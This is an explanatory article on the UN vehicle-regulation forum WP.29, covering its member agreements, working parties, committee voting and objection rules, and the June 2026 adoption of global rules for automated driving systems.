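# WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations: structure, contracting parties, voting rules and industry participation

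## What WP.29 is, who belongs to it and how it is organised

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, usually called by its document code, WP.29, is the United Nations body in which governments write common technical rules for road vehicles, from headlamps and seat belts to exhaust emissions. It administers three international agreements, and the countries that have joined an agreement vote on the rules made under it. In June 2026 they adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving while switched on. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks WP.29's papers, carries the secretariat's summary of those votes in *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Only governments vote, but carmakers, parts suppliers and engineering societies attend the meetings and help write the drafts.

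### From a European working party to a world forum

WP.29 is one of several working parties under the Inland Transport Committee of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE, which dates from 1947, is one of five regional commissions overseen by the UN's Economic and Social Council. It has 56 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, including the United States and Canada. *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), UNECE's handbook for governments thinking of joining WP.29, describes it as a permanent discussion forum within the committee.

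WP.29 began work in 1952 and initially focused on Europe. Governments concluded the first of its agreements in Geneva in 1958 so that vehicles and parts could cross borders within Europe without being tested again in each country. Until 2000 it was called the Working Party on the Construction of Vehicles. By then its membership extended beyond Europe. Japan joined the 1958 Agreement in 1998, and in the same year the United States became the first to sign a second agreement, meant for all regions of the world. In November 1999 WP.29 adopted a new name and new rules, published as UNECE's *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (1999), and both took effect at its session of March 2000. Under those rules, a country outside UNECE's region becomes a full participant, with a vote, once it joins any one of the agreements. The world forum formally remains a working party of UNECE, a regional commission.

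### Why there are two main agreements

In a country that uses type approval, a manufacturer of headlamps, for example, submits a lamp to a government approval authority before selling it. The authority has the lamp tested and, if it passes, certifies that this type of lamp meets the rule. The manufacturer then certifies that every lamp it puts on the market is identical to the approved one. A lamp that Germany approves under the 1958 Agreement carries the mark E1, and every other approving country has its own number.

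Any other country that applies the same UN Regulation (a technical rule under the 1958 Agreement) must accept the German approval and may not test the lamp again. This duty is called mutual recognition. For decades it covered only parts and systems, but since July 2018 UN Regulation No. 0 has extended it to whole passenger cars.

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the lamp complies with the applicable standard, which in the United States is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108. No authority examines the lamp before sale, but authorities can check compliance afterwards by taking samples from the market.

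The two systems are hard to combine. A self-certifying country issues no approvals for others to recognise, and accepting theirs would mean admitting lamps on the basis of a foreign authority's certificate. The 1958 Agreement is still open to such countries, as its first article recognises self-certification as an alternative procedure. The United States has never joined. The Republic of Korea, which self-certifies, joined in 2004 but declared at the time that it was not bound by any of the regulations.

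Japan, the United States and the European Community led the negotiation of the 1998 Agreement. Its parties agree on the text of global technical regulations (UN GTRs) but don't have to recognise each other's approvals. Each party uses its own procedures to put a UN GTR into law and enforce it. Germany could therefore apply a common headlamp requirement through type approval, and the United States could apply it through self-certification. UNECE explains that the arrangement also suits any country that is not ready to accept foreign approvals, whatever system it uses at home.

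A third agreement, signed in Vienna in 1997, deals with vehicles already on the road. Its parties recognise each other's inspection certificates and vote on uniform rules for periodic technical inspections through their committee, AC.4. Its membership has stayed small. Germany, France and the United Kingdom signed it in 1997 but have not ratified it.

### Taking part, joining an agreement, applying a regulation

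People often call a country a "member of WP.29", which can mean any of three things.

Any UN member state can take part in WP.29 simply by writing to the secretariat. UNECE members are automatically full participants, while a country from outside the region that has joined none of the agreements may speak in a consultative capacity but cannot vote. Some countries attend for a long time without joining an agreement. Japan had attended since 1977, according to the transport ministry (MLIT) overview *自動車基準調和世界フォーラム（WP.29）の概要*, and joined the 1958 Agreement 21 years later.

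To become a contracting party, a country deposits a treaty instrument with the UN Secretary-General, signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The agreement enters into force for that country sixty days later. A regional economic integration organization, meaning a body of states with powers of its own, can join in the same way. In practice this is the European Union.

Each party to the 1958 Agreement chooses which UN Regulations it will apply. Cambodia joined in February 2026 with a declaration that no regulation would bind it until it gave further notice (United Nations, 2026). Mongolia joined in April without a declaration, so all 184 regulations then in the agreement entered into force for it on 28 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Most parties fall between these two extremes. Andorra, for instance, accepted eight regulations when it joined. The number of parties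 applying each regulation therefore varies. GlobalAutoRegs figures for November 2025 show 59 parties applying No. 154, on emissions tests for cars, and 50 applying No. 90, on replacement brake parts.

This is worth remembering when reading the membership figures.

| Agreement | What its parties produce | Parties in 2026 | Voting committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | UN Regulations, with mutual recognition of approvals | 62 | AC.1 |
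| 1998 | UN GTRs, without mutual recognition | 40 | AC.3 |
| 1997 | UN Rules on periodic inspection | 18 | AC.4 |

The United Nations treaty database and UNECE count the parties to the 1958 Agreement differently. The database listed 60 after Uzbekistan joined in October 2025, and Cambodia and Mongolia brought the total to 62 by the end of June 2026. UNECE's record of an AC.1 vote in March 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, already gives 62 parties, although the agreement was not yet in force for Cambodia or Mongolia. One reason for the difference is that UNECE's list includes Ireland, Cyprus and Malta, which never deposited instruments of their own and belong through the European Union.

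The same database lists 40 parties to the 1998 Agreement in its entry for the United Nations' *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles*. The figure of 18 parties to the 1997 Agreement comes from the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, in its entry for the *Agreement concerning the adoption of uniform conditions for periodical technical inspections*. The most recent party listed there is Armenia, bound since April 2026.

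Of the 40 parties to the 1998 Agreement, 34 have also joined the other main agreement, that of 1958. They include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, the Republic of Korea, Russia, Australia and Türkiye. The other six are the United States, Canada, China, India, Tajikistan and Cyprus, although Cyprus is covered by the Union's membership. The United States, Canada, China and India, four of the world's largest car markets, therefore take part in writing global regulations but have no duty to accept anyone else's approvals. Another 28 parties to the 1958 Agreement have not joined the 1998 one, including Poland, Switzerland, Thailand and Viet Nam.

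### The six working parties

WP.29 meets three times a year, in March, June and November. This leaves too little time to draft technical text, so six permanent working parties of experts do the drafting, each usually meeting twice a year. Their codes begin with GR, from the French *Groupes des Rapporteurs*.

| Working party | Subject | A regulation it looks after |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | Lighting and light-signalling | No. 149, headlamps and other lamps that light the road |
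| GRSG | General safety | No. 107, construction of buses and coaches |
| GRSP | Passive safety, meaning protection in a crash | No. 129, child seats |
| GRPE | Pollution and energy | No. 83, exhaust emissions of cars |
| GRBP | Noise and tyres | No. 51, vehicle noise |
| GRVA | Automated, autonomous and connected vehicles | No. 171, driver control assistance systems |

GRVA is the newest working party. WP.29 created it in 2018 by converting GRRF, the working party on brakes and running gear, to handle automated driving. In November 2018, WP.29 moved tyres to the noise group, whose code changed from GRB to GRBP, while GRVA kept brakes and steering. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2025) for the November 2025 session lists amendments from GRVA on steering equipment and replacement brake parts, and one on software updates.

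### Informal working groups

Much of the drafting happens in informal working groups, one level below the working parties. WP.29 or a working party sets up each group for a particular task, approves its terms of reference and sets a deadline. Industry experts can join on the same footing as officials because the groups adopt nothing themselves. UNECE noted in 2019 that WP.29 had traditionally kept such groups to a minimum, but that complex new technology was making them more necessary.

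One example is the informal group on artificial intelligence, which reports directly to WP.29 because AI in vehicles involves the subjects of several working parties. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, when WP.29 decided to create the group, the United States asked that its leadership reflect WP.29's global membership, and two engineering bodies, IEEE and SAE International, offered to run its secretariat. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to GRVA*, officials from the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States co-chair the group. Its secretaries come from IEEE, SAE and CITA, the international association for vehicle inspection.

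The group has collected literature on safety systems that use AI, agreed working definitions and listed use cases. It is writing a reference document, not a regulation, on how the industry uses AI and the benefits and risks of doing so. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic* lists comments from Canada, France, OICA and CLEPA (the associations of carmakers and of European parts suppliers), and the American Automotive Policy Council on a draft circulated in the spring of 2026. The group was to finish in 2026, but in June of that year WP.29 gave it another twelve months. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group was still redrafting sections in November 2026 and that the document is due at WP.29 as a formal paper in June 2027.

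### AC.2, the steering committee

With six working parties and dozens of informal groups, somebody has to decide what comes first. That is the job of AC.2, in full the Administrative Committee for the Coordination of Work. Its members are

- the chair and vice-chairs of WP.29;
- the chairs and vice-chairs of the committees for the three agreements;
- the chairs and vice-chairs of the six working parties;
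- representatives of the European Union, Japan and the United States.

The last three, which led the negotiation of the 1998 Agreement, have guaranteed seats whoever holds office. No other government does, so China or India can become a member of AC.2 only when one of its officials is elected chair or vice-chair.

AC.2 meets before each WP.29 session, normally under WP.29's chair. It proposes the programme of work and the agenda, reviews the working parties' reports and identifies the items WP.29 needs to act on. Formally, it only makes recommendations, which WP.29 can change, except that it decides itself whether to admit organizations that lack consultative status with the Economic and Social Council.

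WP.29's work programme has become crowded enough to draw complaints. In June 2025, OICA opened a discussion on streamlining the forum's regulatory work. A proposal posted on GlobalAutoRegs would create an informal group to recommend, by November 2028, how WP.29 should rank its projects by urgency, expected benefit and the resources required.

### How a proposal travels

A new rule starts as a written proposal from a participant. AC.2 checks that the proposal falls within WP.29's mandate and recommends it for the programme of work. If WP.29 agrees, it assigns the proposal to a working party, which may hand the drafting to an informal group. Before sending a text to WP.29, the working party must consider the available technology, the benefits and costs at different levels of strictness, and the fit with existing rules. WP.29 then reviews the text in open session, where every participant may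 comment. It either returns the draft for more work or passes it to the committee of the agreement concerned for a vote.

This takes years for anything substantial. In the next phase of the ADS rules, for example, the informal group would bring intermediate drafts to GRVA by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the request for authorization. WP.29 and the voting committees could take them up only after that.

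### Decisions of WP.29 and votes under the agreements

In WP.29 itself, each participating country has one vote, and decisions require a simple majority of those present and voting. The European Union may vote in place of its member states, casting one vote for each member state taking part. A third of the participants must be present for a quorum, a rule taken from the Inland Transport Committee. The working parties follow the same rules of procedure as far as these are suitable for them.

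Formal votes at this level seem to be uncommon. WP.29 normally forwards a draft when nobody raises a substantive objection. When a vote looked possible on the terms of reference of an informal group on periodic inspections, the agenda item, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, included an explanation of the voting rules and quorum that would apply.

WP.29's decisions on drafts are recommendations. The vote with legal consequences takes place in the committee of the relevant agreement, under that agreement's rules rather than WP.29's simple majority. AC.1 needs four-fifths of the votes to adopt a UN Regulation, while a single vote against is enough to stop a UN GTR in AC.3. The committees meet during the WP.29 week (all three met on 12 November 2025), so the two steps are easily confused. Even the European Commission confused them in a paper proposing the Union's position for June 2026, held in the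 register of the Council of the EU, where it wrote that WP.29 itself adopts proposals by qualified majority or by consensus.

The difference matters most to countries that belong to only one agreement. The United States, for example, can vote in WP.29 on whether a draft UN Regulation is ready to go forward, but it cannot vote in AC.1, where the parties to the 1958 Agreement decide whether to adopt the draft.

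## The 1958 Agreement: how regulations are voted and how a country can refuse them

The 1958 Agreement sets AC.1's voting rules. The current version, Revision 3, has been in force since 14 September 2017, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015) reproduces its text. A government has two chances to refuse a draft. It can vote against it in AC.1, and it can also send the UN Secretary-General an objection within six months of the parties being notified of the result. A vote against the draft has no effect unless other parties also vote against it, but a government that objects to a new regulation keeps it from taking effect in its own country, even if no other party objects.

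### Who votes on what

The rules differ for a new UN Regulation, an amendment to an existing one, and an amendment to the Agreement's schedules. The schedules are eight annexes with procedures common to all regulations, such as those for appointing testing laboratories, numbering approvals and checking that a factory still makes what the authorities approved.

| | New UN Regulation | Amendment to a UN Regulation | Amendment to the schedules |
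|---|---|---|---|
| Who may vote | All parties | Parties applying that regulation | Parties applying at least one regulation |
| Quorum | Half of all parties | Half of the parties applying it | Half of the parties applying at least one |
| Majority of those present and voting | Four-fifths | Four-fifths | Unanimity |
| Proxy votes | No | No | No |
| Later objections that stop it for everyone | More than one-fifth of all parties | More than one-fifth of the parties applying it | One |

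Each country has one vote. Cambodia joined without accepting any regulation, so it can vote on whether to adopt a new regulation but not on changes to existing regulations or to the schedules.

An absent party makes the quorum harder to reach, but its absence doesn't count as a vote against a proposal. Under normal UN practice, an abstention doesn't count as a vote either. The Agreement has no provision for proxies, so a government that cannot send anyone to Geneva loses its vote. Only a regional economic integration organization may cast votes for others, and only for its own members. AC.1's agenda for March 2020, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposals for amendments and corrigenda to existing UN Regulations* (2020), sets out the same rules.

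AC.1 also votes on requests to approve products with new technology that an existing regulation does not cover and that cannot meet the regulation's requirements. The voting rules are the same as for amendments.

### The European Union's votes

The European Union casts its member states' votes and has no extra vote of its own. It therefore has 27 votes on a new regulation. On an amendment, it can cast only the votes of the member states that apply the regulation.

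Before each session, the Council, in which the member governments sit, decides how the Union's delegates will use these votes, under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. For the session that opened on 10 March 2026, it did so five days earlier. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/563* (2026) instructs the delegates to vote for every document on an attached list, which includes five new regulations, amendments to 18 existing ones and a change to Schedule 2. The delegates may agree to minor technical changes on their own. A larger change would presumably need another decision, which gives other governments a good reason to settle disagreements with the Union before the session starts.

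Even a corrigendum, which only corrects an existing text, needs a position from the Council of the EU, according to the Commission's June 2026 proposal in the Council's register.

### From two-thirds to four-fifths

Before Revision 3, AC.1 needed only two-thirds of the votes to adopt a text. The European Union had 28 members in 2014, so its votes alone were enough whenever 42 or fewer parties voted.

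Other governments used the negotiations on Revision 3 to change this. In June 2014 Russia asked for a majority of at least three-quarters. Japan preferred four-fifths and said that several Asian parties, and some countries thinking of joining, agreed. That November Japan presented a proposal to raise the threshold, on behalf of itself, Australia, Malaysia and Russia. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to increase the majority threshold for adoption of UN Regulation texts* (2014) notes that the Union could reach two-thirds by itself. India, which was considering whether to join, said at the same meeting that it would ideally want consensus.

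According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement* (2015), the Commission called the proposal a good basis for discussion within the Union, but the member states were still consulting in March 2015. By October the European Commission (2015) supported the proposed changes, including the higher threshold, concluding that they would make the Agreement more attractive to countries outside the Union. There was also a practical reason to compromise, since a single objection from any party would have stopped Revision 3 as a whole, including its provisions on approving whole vehicles.

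The same veto may explain why the Agreement does not allow proxy voting. An earlier draft did, and Australia supported this because distance made it hard for some delegations to attend. Russia argued that proxy voting conflicted with the UN Charter. The UN's Office of Legal Affairs considered it legally acceptable, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advice from OLA regarding the amendments to the 1958 Agreement* (2013), but Russia still proposed deleting the article that allowed it, and the final text omits that article.

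A November 2023 vote in AC.1 to amend UN Regulation No. 0, on the approval of whole cars, helps show what the higher threshold changed. GlobalAutoRegs records that 39 of the 57 parties applying the regulation were present and that all of them voted in favour. Suppose, only as an illustration, that the 39 included the Union's 27 members and that the Union and the other 12 parties had disagreed.

- Two-thirds of 39 is 26, so the Union's 27 votes would have carried the amendment under the old rule.
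- Four-fifths of 39 is 31.2, which means 32 votes. The Union would now need five more.
- Blocking used to take 14 votes, more than the other 12 parties had between them. It now takes eight.

The Union can still block anything in such a vote, but it can no longer be sure of outvoting all the other parties, because that depends on attendance. Its 27 votes are enough for a four-fifths majority when up to 33 parties are present, and the quorum for a new regulation is 31 of the Agreement's 62 parties. In March 2026, when AC.1 voted on an amendment to No. 177, GlobalAutoRegs counted 35 parties present, so a four-fifths majority required 28 votes, one more than the Union has.

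Split votes like this seem to be rare. Dozens of other amendments passed in November 2023 with no votes against and no abstentions. The threshold probably matters more before a vote, when delegations work out whose objections they have to meet.

### When too few parties are present

In June 2026 AC.1 adopted the new regulation on ADS, No. 185, and 92 amendments adapting existing regulations to automated vehicles, according to the secretariat's summary on GlobalAutoRegs. It postponed votes on amendments to Nos. 35 and 68 to its next session because it had no quorum, according to minutes of a task force meeting on 1 July, also on GlobalAutoRegs. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) lists that session for 17 to 20 November.

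No. 35 covers the arrangement of foot controls, and No. 68 covers the measurement of a vehicle's maximum speed. The postponed amendment to No. 35 seems to come from a 2025 Dutch proposal, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, to exempt automated vehicles without pedals.

Few parties apply either regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 35* listed 38 parties in January 2026, which puts the quorum at 19. Fifteen of the 38 are EU members, so AC.1 needed at least four of the other 23 to reach it. For the speed test, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 68* listed 31 parties in February, 13 of them EU members. The quorum was 16, so AC.1 needed at least three of the other 18.

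For Nos. 35 and 68, the three or four parties needed besides the Union's 27 members have to come from a smaller group than for a regulation that everyone applies. All 62 parties apply No. 177, so its quorum is 31 and the Union's members also leave four to find, but any of the 35 other parties can fill that gap. Japan and Australia apply neither No. 35 nor No. 68, so their delegates don't count towards the quorum for those votes. Some of the parties that do count may not send a delegate to every session.

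This doesn't always happen. In 2025, AC.1 passed an earlier amendment to Regulation No. 35 when 24 of the 35 parties then applying it were present.

The June postponement also helps with an ambiguity in the treaty. The Agreement counts the votes of the Union's member states toward the quorum, without saying that those states must apply the regulation. Read literally, this would let the Union's 27 members meet a quorum of 16 or 19 on their own. Given the postponement, AC.1 evidently counts only the member states that apply the regulation.

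### Six months to object

After AC.1 votes to adopt a new regulation, the Secretary-General notifies every party, which starts a six-month period for objections. If more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation does not enter into force for any of them. With 62 parties, that takes 13 objections.

For an amendment, UNECE's executive secretary sends the notice, and only parties that apply the regulation are counted. Based on early 2026 figures, eight objections would stop an amendment to Regulation No. 35, and seven would stop one to No. 68.

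Under Article 6 of the Agreement, the European Union's objection counts for as many votes as its members hold, just as its vote does. The Union could therefore stop a new regulation on its own, even after voting for it.

The whole process usually takes about seven months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gives 2 October 2026 as the provisional entry-into-force date for the amendments that AC.1 adopted in March, and 20 October for four of the new regulations. The ADS regulation, adopted on 24 June, takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

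If objections do not exceed one-fifth, a new regulation enters into force for every party except those that objected, but an amendment binds every party that applies the regulation, including objectors. The summary in UNECE's handbook exempts objectors in both cases, but Article 12 of the Agreement has no such exemption for amendments. A country that cannot accept an amendment has to stop applying the regulation altogether.

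If there is a single objection to an amendment to the schedules within the six months, the amendment fails for all parties. If nobody objects, it enters into force three months later. The clause on this is garbled in the Commission's copy of the treaty. Read literally, it means that an amendment is adopted only if somebody objects, but the next paragraph makes the intended meaning clear.

### Staying out, coming in later and leaving

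A country can most easily refuse existing regulations when it joins the Agreement, as Cambodia did when it refused all of them. If a new regulation is still going through the adoption procedure then, the country has six months from depositing its treaty instrument to object.

Each new regulation that AC.1 adopts enters into force for every existing party that does not opt out. A government can object to the regulation, or it can accept the text but give notice that it will not apply the regulation from the starting date.

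A country that does not apply a regulation can start doing so at any time by notifying the Secretary-General. The regulation takes effect there sixty days later.

A country must give a year's notice before it stops applying a regulation. A GlobalAutoRegs headline dated 30 December 2024 reported that Australia was ceasing to apply No. 147, which covers couplings for agricultural vehicles. If Australia gave notice that day, its obligations lasted until the end of 2025, but if its withdrawal took effect that day, it must have given notice in late 2023.

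When a country leaves, the approvals it has granted remain valid, so its authority must keep checking that factories make the approved product and must act if another party reports a fault. During the year of notice, the country must also accept other parties' approvals, but only under the versions that applied to it when it gave notice. The Netherlands asked for clarification of this point in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consideration of draft Revision 3 to the 1958 Agreement* (2014). A government that dislikes a new amendment can therefore give notice before the amendment enters into force and never have to accept a product approved under it.

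As a last resort, a country can leave the Agreement by giving twelve months' notice. Approvals it has granted stay valid for another twelve months after it leaves.

No party can accept only part of a regulation. In 2014 India wanted parties to be able to apply a regulation to only some vehicle categories and to choose which versions to accept. Revision 3 allows neither. Beyond the right to decline whole regulations, it permits only one reservation, on the settlement of disputes.

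### Older and newer versions

A country that applies a UN Regulation can keep its own national requirements, provided it accepts approvals under the latest version of that Regulation as an alternative.

Each major change to a regulation comes as a numbered series of amendments that sets new technical requirements. The Council's list for March 2026 included a 09 series for No. 83, on exhaust emissions from cars. Once the 09 series is in force, a country applying No. 83 must admit cars that another party has approved under it, even if the country would rather stay with the 08 series.

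The authority of a country that keeps the 08 series may continue to approve cars under it. Other parties don't have to accept those approvals unless the transitional provisions of the 09 series require them to for a time. Keeping the older series can therefore suit manufacturers that sell only at home, but exporters will need approvals under the new one.

Regulation No. 0, which covers whole-vehicle approval, can contain several levels of stringency, and a party has to accept only approvals at the highest level of the latest version.

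A country can still ban the sale of an approved product, such as a headlamp, that turns out not to meet the technical requirements, until the fault is corrected. It must first weigh the effect on matters such as safety or the environment, and inform the secretariat of the ban. The country that issued the approval normally has three months to get the product corrected. If the product still doesn't comply, that country must suspend or withdraw the approval.

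### Absent parties and changes of mind

When AC.1 voted on an amendment to No. 177 in March 2026, 27 of the 62 parties applying No. 177 were absent. Any of the 62 could object during the following six months, but the amendment would bind them all, including the absent ones, unless more than one-fifth objected.

If the vote had been on a new regulation, each absent government could have opted out by objecting in time. A government that did not reply would have had to apply the regulation.

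The right to object does not depend on how a party voted. A government can vote for a new regulation in June and object in September, and the regulation will not take effect in that country. If it objects to an amendment, its objection counts towards the one-fifth but does not exempt it from the amendment. A government that voted against a new regulation in AC.1 must still send an objection to avoid being bound by it.

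## The 1998 Agreement: consensus, and what a yes vote commits a country to

AC.3, the committee of parties to the 1998 Agreement, establishes UN GTRs by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others support. A vote in favour commits a country to much less than under the 1958 Agreement. The country must put the GTR through its own lawmaking procedure, but it may then adopt a different rule or none at all.

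### Consensus, abstention and absence

AC.3's voting rules are in Annex B of the treaty. At least half of the parties must be present for a vote, and for this purpose the European Union and its member states count as one party. The Agreement has 40 parties, including the EU and 14 of its member states, so the total for the quorum is 26 and at least 13 must be present.

Each party has one vote and must be present to cast it. The European Union casts the votes of its members that have joined the Agreement, and those members don't have to attend. It therefore has 14 votes in AC.3, compared with 27 in AC.1.

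A vote passes by consensus if no party present and voting objects. Annex B treats a party that abstains as not voting, so an abstention can't stop a GTR. An absence can't stop one either, unless it leaves AC.3 without a quorum.

A party that votes no must send the UN Secretary-General a written explanation within 60 days. If it doesn't, its vote counts as a vote in favour, and it presumably takes on the duties of a yes vote as well. If every objecting party misses the deadline, the GTR counts as established from the following day. The treaty sets no standard for the explanation, so even a weak reason blocks a GTR if it is sent on time.

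Amending a GTR requires the same consensus. An amendment to the Agreement itself also requires consensus, and any party, including one that was absent from the vote, can then block it by objecting within six months.

AC.3 has sometimes met with only one or two parties more than its quorum. In June 2018, 12 parties attended and the quorum was 11, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1998 Agreement* (2018). A year later, 14 attended and the quorum was 12, according to the report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Establishment of the Executive Committee (AC.3) of the 1998 Agreement Fifty-fifth session* (2019).

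### The Compendium of Candidates

AC.3 keeps two lists. The Global Registry contains the GTRs it has established. The Compendium of Candidates contains national and regional rules, such as the US headlamp standard, No. 108, that governments have proposed as possible models for a GTR. A listing in the Compendium doesn't oblige any other country to do anything, but a working party harmonising existing rules on the same subject has to review the listed rule.

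A listing requires much less than consensus. It passes with yes votes from a third of the parties voting, or a third of the votes cast, whichever is easier to reach, as long as the European Union, Japan or the United States is among those voting yes.

If the 12 parties that voted for the ADS GTR in June 2026 had been voting on whether to list a rule, the European Union could have listed it by itself, because it held 14 of their 25 votes. Japan or the United States would have needed the support of three other parties, or of the Union alone. A Chinese rule would have failed without support from the Union, Japan or the United States, even if all nine other parties had voted for it.

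A listing lapses after five years unless AC.3 renews it by the same kind of vote. It also ends when AC.3 establishes a GTR on the same subject or when the country that asked for the listing withdraws it. With renewals, a rule can remain a candidate for a long time. GlobalAutoRegs lists seven US requests from September 2025 for another five years, on subjects including headlamps, car brakes, tyres and child seats. The United States had asked for the same extension for those four in 2020.

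### The original negotiators and the choice of officers

The Agreement was to enter into force once five parties had joined, including the European Community, Japan and the United States. By the deadline in September 1999, only the United States, Japan and Canada had joined. A fallback clause then required eight parties, including at least one of the European Community, Japan and the United States. Russia became the eighth party on 26 July 2000, according to the United Nations list of parties, and the Agreement entered into force thirty days later.

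Annex B reserves no office for these three. AC.3 elects a chair and a vice-chair at its first session each year, by two-thirds of the parties voting. The two must come from different parties, and no party may hold the same office for more than two years running. In practice, the parties have followed interim election agreements that centre on the original principal negotiators. Japan chaired the June 2018 session, and the United States chaired the June 2019 session.

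AC.3 has recently discussed revising these agreements so that other parties can participate more widely. GlobalAutoRegs' *GRSG* mentions the discussion in a summary of the November 2025 and March 2026 sessions, along with efforts to make the officers of WP.29 and its subsidiary groups more representative of the world. A change would not require a treaty amendment, since the parties could elect someone else. It would affect the membership of AC.2, the steering committee, because AC.3's officers sit on it.

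### What a yes vote requires

A GTR enters the Global Registry on the day of the vote, and there is no later period for objections. It doesn't change any country's law that day. Under Article 7 of the Agreement, each party that voted in favour must

- submit the GTR to the procedure it normally uses to adopt such rules, and try to reach a final decision quickly;
- notify the Secretary-General within 60 days if it adopts the GTR, and say when it will start applying it;
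- notify the Secretary-General within 60 days if it decides against adoption, and give its reasons;
- report on its progress if it has made no decision after a year, and again every year until it does.

Parties that abstained or were absent don't have to start this process, but if they adopt the GTR anyway, they must notify the Secretary-General within the same 60 days. Parties that voted yes have no final deadline for deciding and face no penalty if they decide against the GTR. A country that has adopted one can later change or repeal its national version if it first gives notice and explains why. The preamble also recognises the right to keep stricter rules than the global ones.

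The 1998 Agreement does not provide for mutual recognition. Even if Germany and the United States wrote the same GTR on brakes into law word for word, a manufacturer with a German approval would still have to certify the car under US law to sell it in the United States. A country may let in products that comply with a GTR it hasn't adopted, which the treaty calls "accepting" them. It can stop after giving notice.

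### How far parties follow through

Annual reports are supposed to show what members have done about each GTR, but AC.3 has had to keep asking members for them. In June 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1998 Agreement* (2023), it reminded them that reporting was one of their main obligations, even when they had taken no action. GlobalAutoRegs' *Situation on priorities and proposals to develop UN GTRs* (2025) reproduces another reminder from November 2025, when reports had just arrived from India and China. Many other governments probably report late or not at all.

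China's latest report, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers 25 GTRs as of 25 October 2026. China counts 23 as adopted, some with modifications. It has not adopted No. 19, on evaporative emissions, or No. 24, which is awaiting a feasibility study connected with China's emission standards for light vehicles.

This is a high rate for an agreement that lets members decline, but the count is China's own and includes voluntary national standards (GB/T) as well as mandatory ones (GB). The treaty defines adoption as putting a GTR into a party's laws and regulations, which a voluntary standard may not do. The number of GTRs that are compulsory in China could therefore be well below 23.

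The AC.3 agenda reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Monitoring of the 1998 Agreement* (2024) recommends the reports of the United States, the European Union and Russia as models. Adopting a regulation can take much longer than reporting on it. AC.3 established GTR No. 9, on protecting pedestrians, in 2008, but the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did not propose a standard that draws on it until September 2024. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* still lists the US requirement as "None", whereas the European Union has phased in pedestrian rules since 2005.

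The US proposal also departs from the GTR. NHTSA made changes to address American safety problems and fit the American legal framework, according to a notice on TBT WTO Indonesia, an Indonesian website for trade notifications. This one case may not be typical of the US record, but it shows how long a decision can take even though the treaty requires only that it be made quickly.

### Drafting the ADS rules twice

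The 1998 Agreement requires a working party drafting a GTR to consider whether the same rule could be established under the 1958 Agreement. For automated driving, one informal working group under GRVA drafted a UN Regulation and a UN GTR at the same time, with the same technical requirements. Its six co-chairs came from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and industry bodies provided its secretaries. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in the last two years of drafting.

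In January 2026 GRVA approved both drafts and asked the secretariat to submit them for a vote in June. The drafts still had passages in square brackets, which mark wording that is not yet final. GRVA finalised the texts in May, when its experts noticed that the informal group had left out some agreed content. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the experts also considered a proposal from the nonprofit Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The group left the question for a meeting in July, after the vote.

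On 24 June 2026, AC.1 adopted UN Regulation No. 185, and AC.3 established the parallel text, now GTR No. 26. In AC.3, 12 parties voted in favour: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, the Republic of Korea, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The quorum is 13, so if no other parties were present, the vote could not have taken place without at least one of the three that abstained.

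The secretariat's summary doesn't give the vote count in AC.1. For comparison, AC.1 voted 35 to none earlier in the year to adopt another new regulation, No. 182 on warnings for drowsy drivers (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026).

Nine of the 12 parties that voted for the GTR also belong to the 1958 Agreement, so the GTR matters most to the other three: the United States, Canada and China. India, which has joined only the 1998 Agreement, neither voted nor abstained, so it doesn't have to start adopting either text.

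### When Regulation No. 185 takes effect

Regulation No. 185 is still formally a draft. The six-month period for objections began on 30 July 2026, when the Secretary-General notified the parties, and about eight weeks remain as of early December. According to the official notice (United Nations, 2026), the regulation will enter into force on the date of its adoption, which would be around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

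This deadline also matters to Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia, the three governments that abstained in AC.3. Because they abstained, they have no duty to start adopting the GTR. But they are also parties to the 1958 Agreement, so No. 185 will take effect for them in January unless they opt out.

### The same rules in four countries

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | UN GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Takes effect in January 2027 unless the EU opts out; Germany must then accept other parties' approvals | The EU must start its adoption procedure |
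| Japan | Takes effect in January 2027 unless Japan opts out; Japan must then accept other parties' approvals | Japan must start its adoption procedure |
| United States | No legal effect | The United States must start its adoption procedure but may decide against the GTR |
| China | No legal effect | China must start its adoption procedure but may decide against the GTR |

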